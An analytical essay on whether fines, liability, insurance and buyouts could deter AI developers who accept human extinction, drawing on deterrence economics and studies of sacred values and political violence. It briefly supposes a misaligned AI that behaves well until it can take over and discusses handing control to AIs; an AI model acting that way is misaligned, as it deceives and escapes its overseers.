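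Unlike a successionist, the engineer does not care what comes after extinction. Learning that the AI would feel nothing, or would soon break down, would not bother them. They would lose interest only if they learned that the system was safe. Public warnings from people like Hubinger might make a gambler hesitate, but they would encourage this engineer.

Wanting humanity to disappear does not always mean wanting to kill anyone. The best-known group with this aim, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, has ecological reasons and insists that it is not misanthropic, as Eulogies for Everyone's *The World* (2026) explains. A member who takes the word "voluntary" seriously would have to oppose a project that killed people against their will. No well-known AI developer has publicly said they want humanity destroyed as an end in itself, so a developer with that goal remains mostly hypothetical.

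### How many developers accept extinction

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known estimate in 2024. He wrote that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 percent, seem okay with causing human extinction to serve other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not on a survey. Many of them told him that humanity probably did not deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

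Conversations like these could overstate or understate how common such views are. People sometimes defend shocking views for fun, and Critch's colleagues may not be typical of developers elsewhere. But people who hold such views have good reason to hide them from anyone they don't know well. Critch's figure also includes people with motives other than successionism as defined here, such as anger at humanity or putting their own goals or tribe first.

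No survey seems to have asked developers whether they would accept human extinction. The surveys described above asked how likely it is or whether it is their main worry. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that enthusiasm for human replacement is not widespread among AI researchers, though a few percent could still hold that view.

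Observers who know the industry disagree about how much the view matters. Samuel calls it influential and "not a fringe view". Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better took our place, but thinks most people there want humanity to survive. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told the Wall Street Journal that few people hold the belief, but that those who do "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence".

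Even a small share would be a problem for deterrence. Suppose ten people are each able to launch a superintelligence project, and each has the same chance of accepting extinction as Critch's average developer. If that chance is 1 percent, the chance that at least one of the ten accepts extinction is about 10 percent, and if it is 10 percent, the chance rises to about 65 percent. The real chance could be higher if conviction helps drive people to start such projects.

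### Hendrycks's argument about utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, thinks the most dangerous people are well-meaning utilitarians, rather than Verdon's accelerationists. The argument, in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), starts from total utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing across all sentient beings. The theory gives no priority to one's own children or species, which Hendrycks finds appalling. A utilitarian can answer that slave owners also disliked what impartiality required of them, and that an unwelcome conclusion is not necessarily false. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not weaken Hendrycks's prediction about how its followers might behave.

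The next premise is that AIs may become sentient and turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans can. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries". If they are possible, a utilitarian would seem to want them to have all the resources. But AIs might feel nothing, or might suffer. A utilitarian who thought vast suffering as likely as equally vast bliss would expect no net gain in wellbeing from creating them.

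Even a utilitarian who is confident of the AIs' bliss would not need to sacrifice humanity for it. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise in which AIs get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. If those resources were our galaxy's 100 billion or more stars, humans would get at least 10 million, and the AIs would lose almost nothing. Hendrycks replies that nobody can control the outcome so precisely, and that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs.

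The argument therefore also assumes that developers will have to choose between protecting humanity and keeping the chance of AI bliss. The best reply is that a misaligned AI, one whose goals its builders failed to control, would probably not fill the universe with happy minds after wiping out humanity, so the utilitarian would have gained nothing.

A utilitarian loses very little by delaying. Suppose a good future would last a billion years, building today gives a 50 percent chance of it, and ten more years of safety research would raise the chance to 60 percent. Waiting gives up a hundred-millionth of the good future, but the higher chance of reaching it is worth a tenth of that future. A consistent utilitarian should therefore be among the most patient people in the industry, and many utilitarians have indeed spent years warning about extinction.

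This reply works only if building later remains possible. Hendrycks imagines the public voting to limit AIs' power and keep humans in control of society. Some utilitarians would see this as a harmful "lock-in" and might release an AI that could take over. If they value the AI future at 1,000 times the human one, a 10 percent chance of it is worth 100 times as much to them as a guaranteed human future. So a permanent ban might provoke a utilitarian who would have accepted a ten-year pause.

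Hendrycks's premise about who holds these views has weaker support. He points out that Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two central organisations of effective altruism (a movement close to utilitarianism) and now works at Anthropic. He also names marriages linking Anthropic staff to the movement's founders. These ties are not evidence that they all share a moral theory, and Hendrycks concedes that possibly none of the people he names endorses extinction. He also cites newer estimates by Critch that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI will be morally superior, and about 5 percent because it will be fitter to survive. If the groups do not overlap, the total is 15 percent, which is above the top of Critch's earlier range. Hendrycks gives no method for either number, and not everyone who thinks AI will be morally superior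 is a utilitarian.

Finally, believers would have to act on the theory. Hendrycks quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". More people support handing over control than support extinction. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most company leaders know it is a bad solution but have no better one. Most supporters expect people to live comfortably under AI rule, so the estimate doesn't measure how many accept extinction. But humanity's survival would depend on the AI after a handover.

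Hendrycks makes a good case that some utilitarians could accept the risk in some situations, but his case that utilitarians now running AI companies would accept it is weak. The argument also suggests that stopping such people would require showing them that the AI was misaligned or could not feel. They might respond better to that evidence than to a fine.

### Telling conviction apart from money, status and curiosity

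A founder who says that building superintelligence is a moral duty may also be getting rich, becoming famous and working on the most interesting problem they have ever seen. As long as all these motives favor building it, the founder's actions can't reveal which matters most. Krueger's testimony lists the fear that somebody else will build superintelligence, the desire for "tons of money" and, for some people, the wish to see AI replace humanity.

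Sincere belief can also grow out of self-interest. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who build AI feel a painful tension between their work and its dangers, and that ideas that relieve this tension spread among them. The most attractive ideas make the builder a hero. Successionism is one of the less common ideas that relieve the tension, alongside "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a human across most tasks) and the belief that the risk is not that high. Even a belief that someone never doubted might fade if they adopted it to feel better about a well-paid job and the job then disappeared.

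The most useful test is what a person has given up when their conviction conflicted with their interests. They must have valued what they gave up, expected to lose it, and not gained something else they wanted in return. A founder who refuses $500 million for their shares from a buyer who would close the project looks like they are acting from conviction, unless investors have just valued the shares at $2 billion. Taking a pay cut to join a smaller laboratory is similarly ambiguous if the new job comes with stock.

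By this standard, the public evidence about well-known successionists is thin. Sutton seems to have lost little by his remarks. Verdon runs a company that aims to build highly efficient computers, and one of its investors, Garry Tan, has displayed "e/acc" in his social media profile, so Verdon's beliefs and business support each other. Jacobin put Page's fortune at about $120 billion, and someone that rich could give away a billion dollars without noticing much difference. Michael Druggan comes closer to meeting the standard. AI Frontiers recounts that, after expressing accelerationist opinions online, he announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". But he may not have expected to lose his job when he wrote the posts.

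If a person has never faced such a choice, a hypothetical offer can help separate the motives. Suppose an equally careful rival with the same values could finish the system just as quickly, but the founder would have to hand over all their work and never receive any credit. A founder who cares only about the result should accept. One who wants to be remembered for it would refuse, and so might one who simply enjoys the research. A second offer, of an equally absorbing problem in a field where nobody could get hurt, would test for curiosity. People can answer imaginary offers without giving anything up, so a real refusal or resignation is much stronger evidence.

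Sacrifice shows how strongly someone holds a belief, but they may still be open to changing their mind. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* distinguishes fanatics, who are absolutely certain and willing to use any means, from people such as Martin Luther King Jr., who had strong moral convictions but remained open to evidence. A developer might give up a fortune to build superintelligence and still be able to name an experimental result that would make them stop. If they would also let outsiders run the experiment, outsiders still have a way to stop them without a threat.

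## Why a fine can fail against a committed developer

A fine can stop a developer with strong convictions if it would cost them more than the project is worth to them. Becker's rule shows how large the fine must be, once the developer's gain is split into money and conviction. The developer goes ahead when

B + M > p × c × F

where B is the money they would make, M is the money they would give up to see the project succeed, p is the chance that the authorities catch them, c is the chance that someone then collects the fine, and F is the fine. Becker already left room for M by counting psychic income alongside money. Separating the two is useful because a government can estimate B from a company's accounts, whereas M depends on what one person believes.

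Suppose a developer would make $50 million from an illegal training run. The fine is $200 million, the authorities have a 50% chance of catching them, and a court can always collect. The expected fine is $100 million, so a developer who only wants money won't do the run. But if the developer would also give up $1 billion to see the project succeed, the run is worth $1.05 billion to them, and the fine must exceed $2.1 billion to stop them.

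M can be larger than the developer's fortune. A founder who owns $200 million can't spend $1 billion on the project but can refuse an offer of $1 billion to abandon it. If they would make $50 million from the project, refusing suggests M is at least $950 million.

For simplicity, the rule assumes that each dollar lost is equally painful and that the project will succeed. If the project had only a one in ten chance of success, M would count for about a tenth as much, so threats to the project itself may work where fines do not.

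Most fines also fall on companies rather than on the committed people who lead them. A founder who owns a tenth of a company bears only about $20 million of a $200 million fine, and other shareholders bear the rest.

### When the developer cannot pay

A fine above $2.1 billion is a threat only to someone who has that much to lose. A person or company is judgment-proof if they own too little to pay a fine or damages award in full. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a $100,000 liability for an accident exactly like a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only its $100 million.

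Suppose the developer and their insurer can pay at most $300 million between them. Even if the authorities were certain to catch the developer, they could collect only $300 million, and the project is worth $1.05 billion to the developer. Under the extended rule, no fine would deter the developer, even one of $1 trillion.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, because losing everything can hurt more than the dollar figure suggests. Some people would turn down a billion dollars to see a project succeed but would not give up their house for it. A better test is whether the developer would give up everything they own for the project's success. If they would, no fine can deter them, because a fine can't take more than that.

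Limited wealth also affects how carefully people build. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a company with $5 billion in assets whose AI might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose one of three safety programmes:

| Cost of programme | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% |
| $50 million | 0.5% |
| $200 million | 0.1% |

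Suppose the company is under strict liability, so it must pay for the harm even if it was careful. Moving from the cheapest programme to the middle one costs an extra $40 million and halves the risk. Because the company can lose only $5 billion, halving the risk is worth just $25 million to it. If it could pay for the whole catastrophe, the same improvement would be worth $1 billion.

Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would accept the middle programme as reasonable, spending the extra $40 million would remove the company's entire $50 million expected liability, so the upgrade would be worth buying. This is a good argument about companies that want to make money, but it matters less for a developer who accepts a chance of extinction for the sake of an enormous good, since they already want the system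 to be safe. Someone who would welcome extinction could take every precaution the court expects and still build the system.

Developers can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. A founder might put an illegal project into a new company that owns almost nothing. Courts sometimes hold the shareholders responsible, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The court can then collect from the shareholders' own assets, but a founder willing to lose their whole fortune can still ignore the threat.

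### When the developer expects to escape the fine

In FindLaw's summary of Becker's formula, the chance of conviction is the offender's own estimate. The same applies to the chance that the fine will be collected. A developer might expect a superintelligence to make them more powerful than the court, or so useful to the government that nobody would enforce the fine. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that companies and countries in the race believe that intelligence brings power and that they would use it best.

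If the developer thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that anyone will collect the fine, the expected fine in the example falls from $100 million to $40 million. That is less than the $50 million they would make, so even a developer who only wants money goes ahead. The table shows what the fine would have to exceed, assuming a 50 percent chance that the authorities catch the developer.

| Money they would give up for the project | Collection certain | 40% chance of collection | 1% chance of collection |
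|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $250 million | $10 billion |
| $100 million | $300 million | $750 million | $30 billion |
| $1 billion | $2.1 billion | $5.25 billion | $210 billion |

A developer who wrongly believes that their AI will put them above the law is as hard to deter as one who knows it will. Both expect to pay a fine mainly if the project fails, and by then a committed developer has already lost what they cared about most.

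Slow courts weaken the fine further. Aguirre warns that lawsuits over AI would take years. A developer who expects to have a superintelligence in 18 months and a verdict in three years has little reason to think about the fine. Courts could improve their chances of stopping such a developer by freezing the developer's assets as soon as prosecutors bring charges. A freeze might work even on a developer who doesn't care about the fine, because they would no longer have money for computers and staff.

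### Why the penalty has to come before the harm

A penalty that is due only after a disaster can't be collected if the disaster is human extinction. Even a $1 quadrillion fine for causing extinction would therefore add nothing to the expected penalty. Ordinary liability has the same defect, because it makes people pay for harm that has already happened.

Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, a 5 percent chance of causing a smaller disaster and an 85 percent chance of doing no harm. A developer who owns $300 million can expect to pay at most $15 million in damages, 5 percent of what they own. That would not stop someone who expects to make $50 million. A $200 million fine for the training itself, with an even chance of detection, has an expected cost of $100 million. The developer would owe it even if the project did no harm.

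The offence therefore has to be something a court can prove while people are still alive, such as training a system without permission. Aguirre proposes a legal limit of 10^27 arithmetic operations on the total computation behind anything an AI system produces. A prosecutor could then show that a developer broke the limit without proving that the system was dangerous. The limit would need updating, since better methods may produce equally dangerous systems with less computation.

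Ramakrishnan also wants rules that apply before any harm occurs, partly because liability can discourage companies from looking for dangers. A company that investigates a risk and discloses it may give future opponents evidence to use in court. Under these rules, government bodies or neutral experts would check that developers were studying the risks properly and reducing them.

An extinction bounty fines developers before a catastrophe happens. But imposing the fine earlier does not change what the project is worth to the developer, so someone who would pay $1 billion to pursue it will still go ahead if the fine is smaller than that.

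### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance makes developers pay before anything goes wrong, and it can make them pay for more harm than their own assets would cover. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) describes a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected payment is $1,000. If the law requires them to buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a $5,000 premium.

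People who are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay the damages they could owe, have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70 percent of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay.

Insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can see what they are doing. Shavell's earlier paper considers an electricity company with $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its staff, the company may spend less on training, because the insurer will pay for most accidents. An insurer of frontier AI would have a similar problem if it couldn't judge the client's safety work.

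Even perfectly priced insurance might let a committed developer proceed. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm, so full cover costs 10 units. Two thirds of people would gain 5 units from the activity and the rest would gain 15. The insurance requirement stops the people who would gain 5 and allows the others to continue, provided they can afford the premium. Shavell counts this as a success because those who continue gain more than the harm they are expected to cause.

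A committed developer resembles the people who gain 15. Shavell counts gains other than money, such as the pleasure of driving to see a film, so a conviction worth $1 billion to the developer would presumably count too. A government that wants to stop the project would have to reject this way of adding up gains and harms.

Compulsory insurance might still stop committed developers who can't afford it. Suppose the law requires $2 billion of cover and an insurer sees a 50 percent chance of having to pay out the full amount. The premium would be at least $1 billion, and a developer with $200 million couldn't pay it, however strongly they believed in the project. Shavell treats this kind of exclusion as a drawback because it also keeps out poor people whose activities would be worthwhile, but it may be the main reason to require insurance for dangerous AI.

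But the developer could train the system without insurance, so the requirement would need stronger enforcement than another fine, such as officials who can shut down an uninsured project.

A fine-insured bounty faces a further legal obstacle, because Shavell notes that people cannot buy liability insurance against criminal fines and some civil penalties. Banning such insurance can make cautious people more careful, since they bear the loss themselves. A government that wanted insurers to guarantee extinction bounties would have to create an exception to the ban.

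### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He explains in Noema that once the damages from a disaster would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to avoid making the disaster worse. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, when a smaller accident reveals that a company risked a much larger one.

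Suppose a company releases a model that has a 10 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but the company could never pay $1 trillion. To make the company bear that $1 billion before a catastrophe happens, a court would add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, because that accident has only a one in ten chance of happening. If the smaller accident had a 1 percent chance, the court would have to add $100 billion.

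The rarer the warning, the larger the award must be, and the more likely it is to exceed what the company owns. The scheme works best if small accidents are common and have the same causes as large ones. A system that behaves well until it can take over would give nobody a reason to sue. Companies might also fix the faults that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of extinction.

The proposal would require changes to American law. Weil writes in a summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that current law requires proof of negligence and greatly restricts punitive damages. Weil would apply strict liability and make punitive damages easier to obtain. A Harvard talk announcement (2026) adds that the plan would also make companies buy more insurance as their models gained potentially dangerous capabilities.

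Ramakrishnan and two co-authors think liability should mostly fill gaps until the government introduces proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deserves the central role because it directly addresses the main problem with frontier AI. This argument is strong if the main problem is that companies impose risks on other people without paying for them. But liability can't be enough to stop a developer who would accept the risk even after paying for it.

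A $10 billion award would not deter a developer who has $300 million and is willing to lose all of it. A trial might still stop a developer who is gambling on a good outcome, if it produced good evidence that their system is more dangerous than they had thought.

### Making other companies share the cost

When a company can't pay for a disaster, its competitors could cover the rest. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that each company's share should depend on how risky it is, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. Friedman bases the proposal on the state guaranty associations that pay claims when an American insurance company fails.

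This would give companies a strong reason to watch one another. Imagine that a developer with $300 million has a 5 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and that four equally risky rivals would share the remaining cost. Each rival would owe almost $25 billion if it happened, an expected cost of about $1.25 billion, so each could justify spending a lot to prevent it. Friedman suggests that companies might share safety technology and agree to outside audits. They would also have good reason to report an illegal project.

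The developer who caused the disaster would still lose no more than $300 million. Sharing the cost could even make companies more reckless if it saved them from paying everything they could. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make rivals pay only once the responsible company has run out of money. That avoids weakening the existing deterrent but doesn't strengthen it for a committed developer. If anyone stopped such a developer, it would be its rivals.

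Those rivals would need to know about the project and be able to interfere with it. The scheme also gives them no additional financial reason to prevent extinction, since none of them would survive to pay. Friedman accepts that the scheme is not a panacea and works only if courts find companies liable.

Companies may barely notice a fine, so Aguirre would go further and make everyone responsible for a highly dangerous system liable for the harm it causes, with executives personally liable. In case liability is not enough, Aguirre also wants judges to be able to order dangerous work to stop. Such an order can stop a developer no matter how much they value the project, if officials can enforce it by cutting off the computers.

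### Paying everyone in advance

A scheme known as apocalypse insurance would make developers pay people before putting their lives at risk, while those people can still spend the money. This works more like buying permission than like insurance. An ordinary insurance policy against extinction would be very cheap, because the insurer would never have to pay a claim.

Making developers pay in advance avoids the problem that no one can collect a fine after extinction, but the cost would be enormous. If a life is worth $10 million, a developer whose project has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would owe each person $100,000. Even paying 8.2 billion people $100 each would cost $820 billion.

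Many people would also refuse to sell their consent. A parent who already has enough money might not accept any sum in return for a 1 percent chance that their children die. If everyone had to agree, a single refusal would block the project, so the scheme would amount to a ban. A government could set a price on everyone's behalf, but that would force some people to accept a trade they had rejected.

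Developers might try to pay the fine with wealth that does not exist yet. A company that had planned to keep 10 percent of what its superintelligence produced could offer to keep 5 percent and give the rest to the public. A committed developer might gladly do this, since they care more about the project than about getting rich. They would owe nothing if the project failed, and everyone would face the same risk as before. The fine could stop such a developer only if the authorities demanded cash in advance and could prevent anyone who hadn't paid from building.

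### Whether every developer has a price

One objection is that conviction varies. Few people would give up everything for an AI project, and a fine that fails to stop the most committed developer may still stop others. Suppose ten developers would each make $50 million from an illegal project. Three care only about the money. Six would give up $20 million, $40 million, $90 million, $200 million, $500 million and $1 billion respectively to see it succeed, and the last would not abandon it for any amount. The table assumes they can all pay the fine and each has a 50% chance of being caught.

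| Fine | Expected fine | Developers who stop |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $100 million | 5 |
| $300 million | $150 million | 6 |
| $600 million | $300 million | 7 |
| $1.2 billion | $600 million | 8 |
| $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion | 9 |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | 9 |

Raising the fine from $200 million to $2.2 billion stops four more people, which could prevent a great deal of harm. So the objection is right that fines can deter some committed developers. But it fails for the tenth developer, who holds a sacred value, meaning one they refuse to trade for money or other material goods. They may regard the project as most parents regard their children's lives, and a parent who refuses to sell a child for $1 million would also refuse $2 million.

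A fine can fail even against a developer who would stop for a large enough sum. People who say that no amount would sway them may be exaggerating. Someone who turns down $1 billion might accept $10 billion, and no number of refusals can prove that they would refuse every offer. But a fine can't take more than a developer has, so a developer with $300 million who would stop only for $10 billion is as impossible to fine into stopping as one who would refuse any sum.

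The two views predict different responses to larger threats and offers. If conviction is only a matter of degree, a large enough fine should stop every developer who is able to pay it. If some developers won't trade their convictions for any amount of money, some should continue however large the fine. But developers might also continue because they have no more money to lose, so the results of raising fines could be hard to interpret.

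Offering to buy developers out would be a better test than fining them, because a government can offer someone more than they own. If everyone has a price, raising the offer should persuade more developers to accept, until all of them have. A developer who won't trade their convictions for money would reject the largest offer as firmly as the smallest, and might even be insulted by it.

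## How people acting on conviction have responded to threats

Nobody has offered AI developers increasing sums of money to see who keeps refusing, but researchers have studied how people act when money conflicts with a moral rule, and how people committed to a cause respond to harsher punishment. Some threats reduced the conduct they were meant to stop, while others seem to have increased it, an effect called backlash.

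### Fines for late parents

A fine can backfire even on people with no strong convictions. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents collected their children late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Six centres, chosen at random, then began charging 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four changed nothing. Twelve weeks later the six dropped the fine without explanation, and the count continued for another four weeks. The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre each week.

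| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled after parents were fined for it, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. Before it, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have asked them to take their child elsewhere. Once the fine was announced, they could conclude that the worst outcome was a charge of 10 shekels, less than a babysitter earned in an hour. Another explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting and stopped feeling guilty once they paid for it.

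Later studies found the opposite effect. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) examined the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had first consulted parents and explained that lateness was unfair to staff. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child as a last resort. Any of these differences might explain the better result, as might some other change in the town that year.

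In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people in an online survey and asked how late they would expect to be. Fines reduced the lateness people predicted, and the researchers did not find the expected change in moral judgements of lateness. People do not always predict their own behaviour well, so this is weaker evidence than a count of real pickups. Together, though, the two later studies suggest that the Haifa result depends heavily on the size of the fine and how the authorities present it. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves thought that a very large fine would probably have worked.

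The Haifa parents mostly agreed that they ought to be on time, and the fine seems to have weakened that reason for obeying the rule. A committed developer thinks the rule is wrong, so a fine has no such reason to weaken. A fine is more likely to backfire with developers who hold back because they feel uneasy about the work or don't know how the government would react. A maximum fine of $1 million, which a leading AI company earns in minutes, could reassure them that they can afford the worst penalty.

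### Offers of money for sacred values

People are more willing to die for sacred values than for conveniences such as a parent's freedom to be late. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* describes sacred values as stable, tied to a sense of duty, and hard for other people to influence. They may be religious or secular, so a belief that the universe needs superintelligence could in principle be one.

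In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested how people respond to offers involving values they hold sacred. They questioned about 600 Jewish settlers, just over 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. Many participants treated a disputed issue as sacred, such as keeping the land for settlers or the right to return to it for refugees. Each participant read about one of three hypothetical peace deals. The first required their own side to give up the sacred thing. The second added a material benefit, such as money, to the same deal. In the third, the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

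By Becker's reasoning, the second deal should be more attractive than the first, since it offered the same peace plus a payment. But among people who held the issue sacred, it provoked more anger and more support for violence. The third deal reduced their opposition, even though it brought them no money. People who did not hold the issue sacred tended to prefer the deal with the payment, so the anger seems to come from putting a price on something sacred.

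The deals were imaginary, and the researchers measured what people felt and said, not what they did. The experiment also tested offers rather than threats such as fines. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of research by Atran's group, extends the conclusion to threats, warning that "material incentives or punishments could well backfire" with the most devoted people. That is plausible, but the evidence is more direct for offers than for threats.

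Brain scans offer a possible explanation. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* reports a study in Barcelona of people who supported a radical Islamist group. Areas of the brain linked to weighing costs were less active when participants said how willing they were to fight and die for a sacred value than when they considered an ordinary one. One of these areas became active again when they saw that their peers disagreed with them, at least in participants who were sensitive to peer influence. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cautions that the results may not apply to other people, because the researchers chose these participants for their extreme views. Less activity in a brain region also doesn't prove that someone is ignoring costs.

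Some people reconsider when they learn that a conflict threatens something else they care about. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found that information about future losses could change some Israelis' attitudes, though its effect varied by audience. A concrete threat to Israeli democracy could change the attitudes of those who were not religious.

Most salaried developers are probably easier to deter than this suggests. They have not shown that they would give up a job for superintelligence, let alone die for it. Offering a large sum to stop might make the few who do hold the project sacred more determined. Shunning them might have the same effect, since social exclusion can intensify the loyalty of people who identify strongly with a group. Doubts from colleagues they respect might be more likely to dissuade them.

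### Political violence in Northern Ireland and Israel

The largest body of field evidence concerns political violence. It is relevant only because it involves people who already expect to sacrifice a lot for a cause, and governments that tried to deter them by making the consequences worse. AI developers are not terrorists, and these studies are not evidence about their conduct or character. Many experts expected such threats to fail. In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005/06) quote a RAND study that called deterrence "too limiting and too naïve" for the war on terrorism, but they think governments can still deter terrorists' supporters.

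*The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) estimated how the risk of new attacks by Irish republicans changed after six British measures between 1969 and 1992. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the risk rose after three of the measures, did not change after two, and fell after one, Operation Motorman in 1972. In that operation, Britain used more than 30,000 troops to retake areas that paramilitaries controlled.

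LaFree and colleagues count Motorman as deterrence. But soldiers on the streets also make attacks harder to carry out, so the operation may be better evidence for denial or prevention than for the threat of punishment. The apparent backlash might also have happened anyway, because governments tend to crack down when a conflict is getting worse. Each measure happened only once, so it is hard to separate its effect from everything else that was going on.

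For *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) used software to search about 243,000 Reuters articles from 1987 to 2004 and collected 6,070 actions by the Israeli government, most of them toward Palestinians. They rated each action on a scale from full concessions to deadly force, then compared each month's actions with the number of Palestinian attacks the next month.

More Israeli repression did not reduce Palestinian attacks in any of the three periods studied. During the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, attacks increased after months with more repression, but fell as conciliatory actions, such as lifting a curfew or agreeing to talks, became more common. Over the three periods combined, attacks fell only after months with more than about eight conciliatory actions, and taking only a few may have led to more attacks.

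Dugan and Chenoweth's finding about conciliation is open to doubt. Alimi and Maney (2022), in *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence*, point out that news reports give a distorted picture because governments try to hide repression and publicise their concessions. Using mainly declassified security records from the First Intifada, between 1987 and 1992, they found no support for the claim that conciliation reduced attacks. They did not re-examine the Second Intifada, where Dugan and Chenoweth had found the clearest effect.

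Dugan and Chenoweth explain the failure of repression with a version of Becker's formula. An attacker expects the attack to help a whole movement, but the punishment affects only one person. Even death may not outweigh the expected gain, as suicide attacks show. They conclude that to deter, a penalty has to affect more than the individual.

Israel tried to deter suicide attacks by demolishing the homes of attackers and of others it suspected of involvement in violence. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) compared 628 of these punitive demolitions with the home districts of 150 suicide attackers between 2000 and 2005. Each demolition reduced the number of suicide attackers from the same district by about 6 percent in the following month. The effect faded over the next few months, and demolitions in neighbouring districts had no significant effect, although the same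 policy applied everywhere. The study could not trace where other kinds of attackers came from, so it could not rule out that some people switched to a different form of violence.

The army also destroyed 1,172 houses in 2004 and 2005 because of their location, for example near the Egyptian border, rather than anything the residents had done. Each of these demolitions raised the number of suicide attackers from the district by about 5 percent. This result is statistically significant only when the analysis excludes the city of Rafah, where the army destroyed far more houses than anywhere else.

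Some people who were prepared to die still seem to have cared whether their relatives kept a home. Human rights organisations have called the punitive demolition of family homes a war crime because it punishes innocent people, and no decent legal system would threaten a developer's family this way. But ordinary penalties also affect families. A developer with children might accept prison for the sake of superintelligence and still hesitate if a fine would cost the family its house.

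### American laws protecting abortion clinics

Violence and harassment at American abortion clinics are a closer comparison, because the government responded mostly with ordinary legal penalties. Some states passed laws to protect clinics. In 1994 Congress passed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act, which made it a federal crime to use force, threats or physical obstruction to stop people from getting or providing an abortion.

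Bartholomew (2012), in *The Utility of Deterrence-Based Sanctions in the Prevention of Violence*, used records from 1975 to 2008 to compare the number of offences in each state before and after these laws. The expected number doubled after a state passed a law and rose by 76 percent after the federal FACE Act. Bartholomew had predicted that minor offenders would be easier to deter than violent extremists because they usually have more to lose, but harassment and vandalism also increased, by 77 percent after state laws and 104 percent after the FACE Act.

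These figures probably overstate the backlash. Congress acted after violence had escalated for years and an extremist had murdered a doctor in Florida. Bartholomew's method controls for permanent differences between states, but not for the movement becoming angrier at about the time legislators responded. Clinics may also have reported more incidents once there was a law against such acts. Bartholomew notes that an earlier comparison of states found no effect in either direction. The evidence that the laws failed to reduce offences is therefore stronger than the evidence that they caused more.

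In 2025 the federal government weakened the threat of prosecution for blockading abortion clinics. President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the FACE Act, and the Justice Department said it would enforce the law for abortion clinics only in "extraordinary circumstances". According to the National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report*, blockades rose from one in 2024 to six in 2025, and reports of obstruction rose from 689 to 3,148. Two of the people Trump had pardoned took part in invading a Pennsylvania clinic in July 2025.

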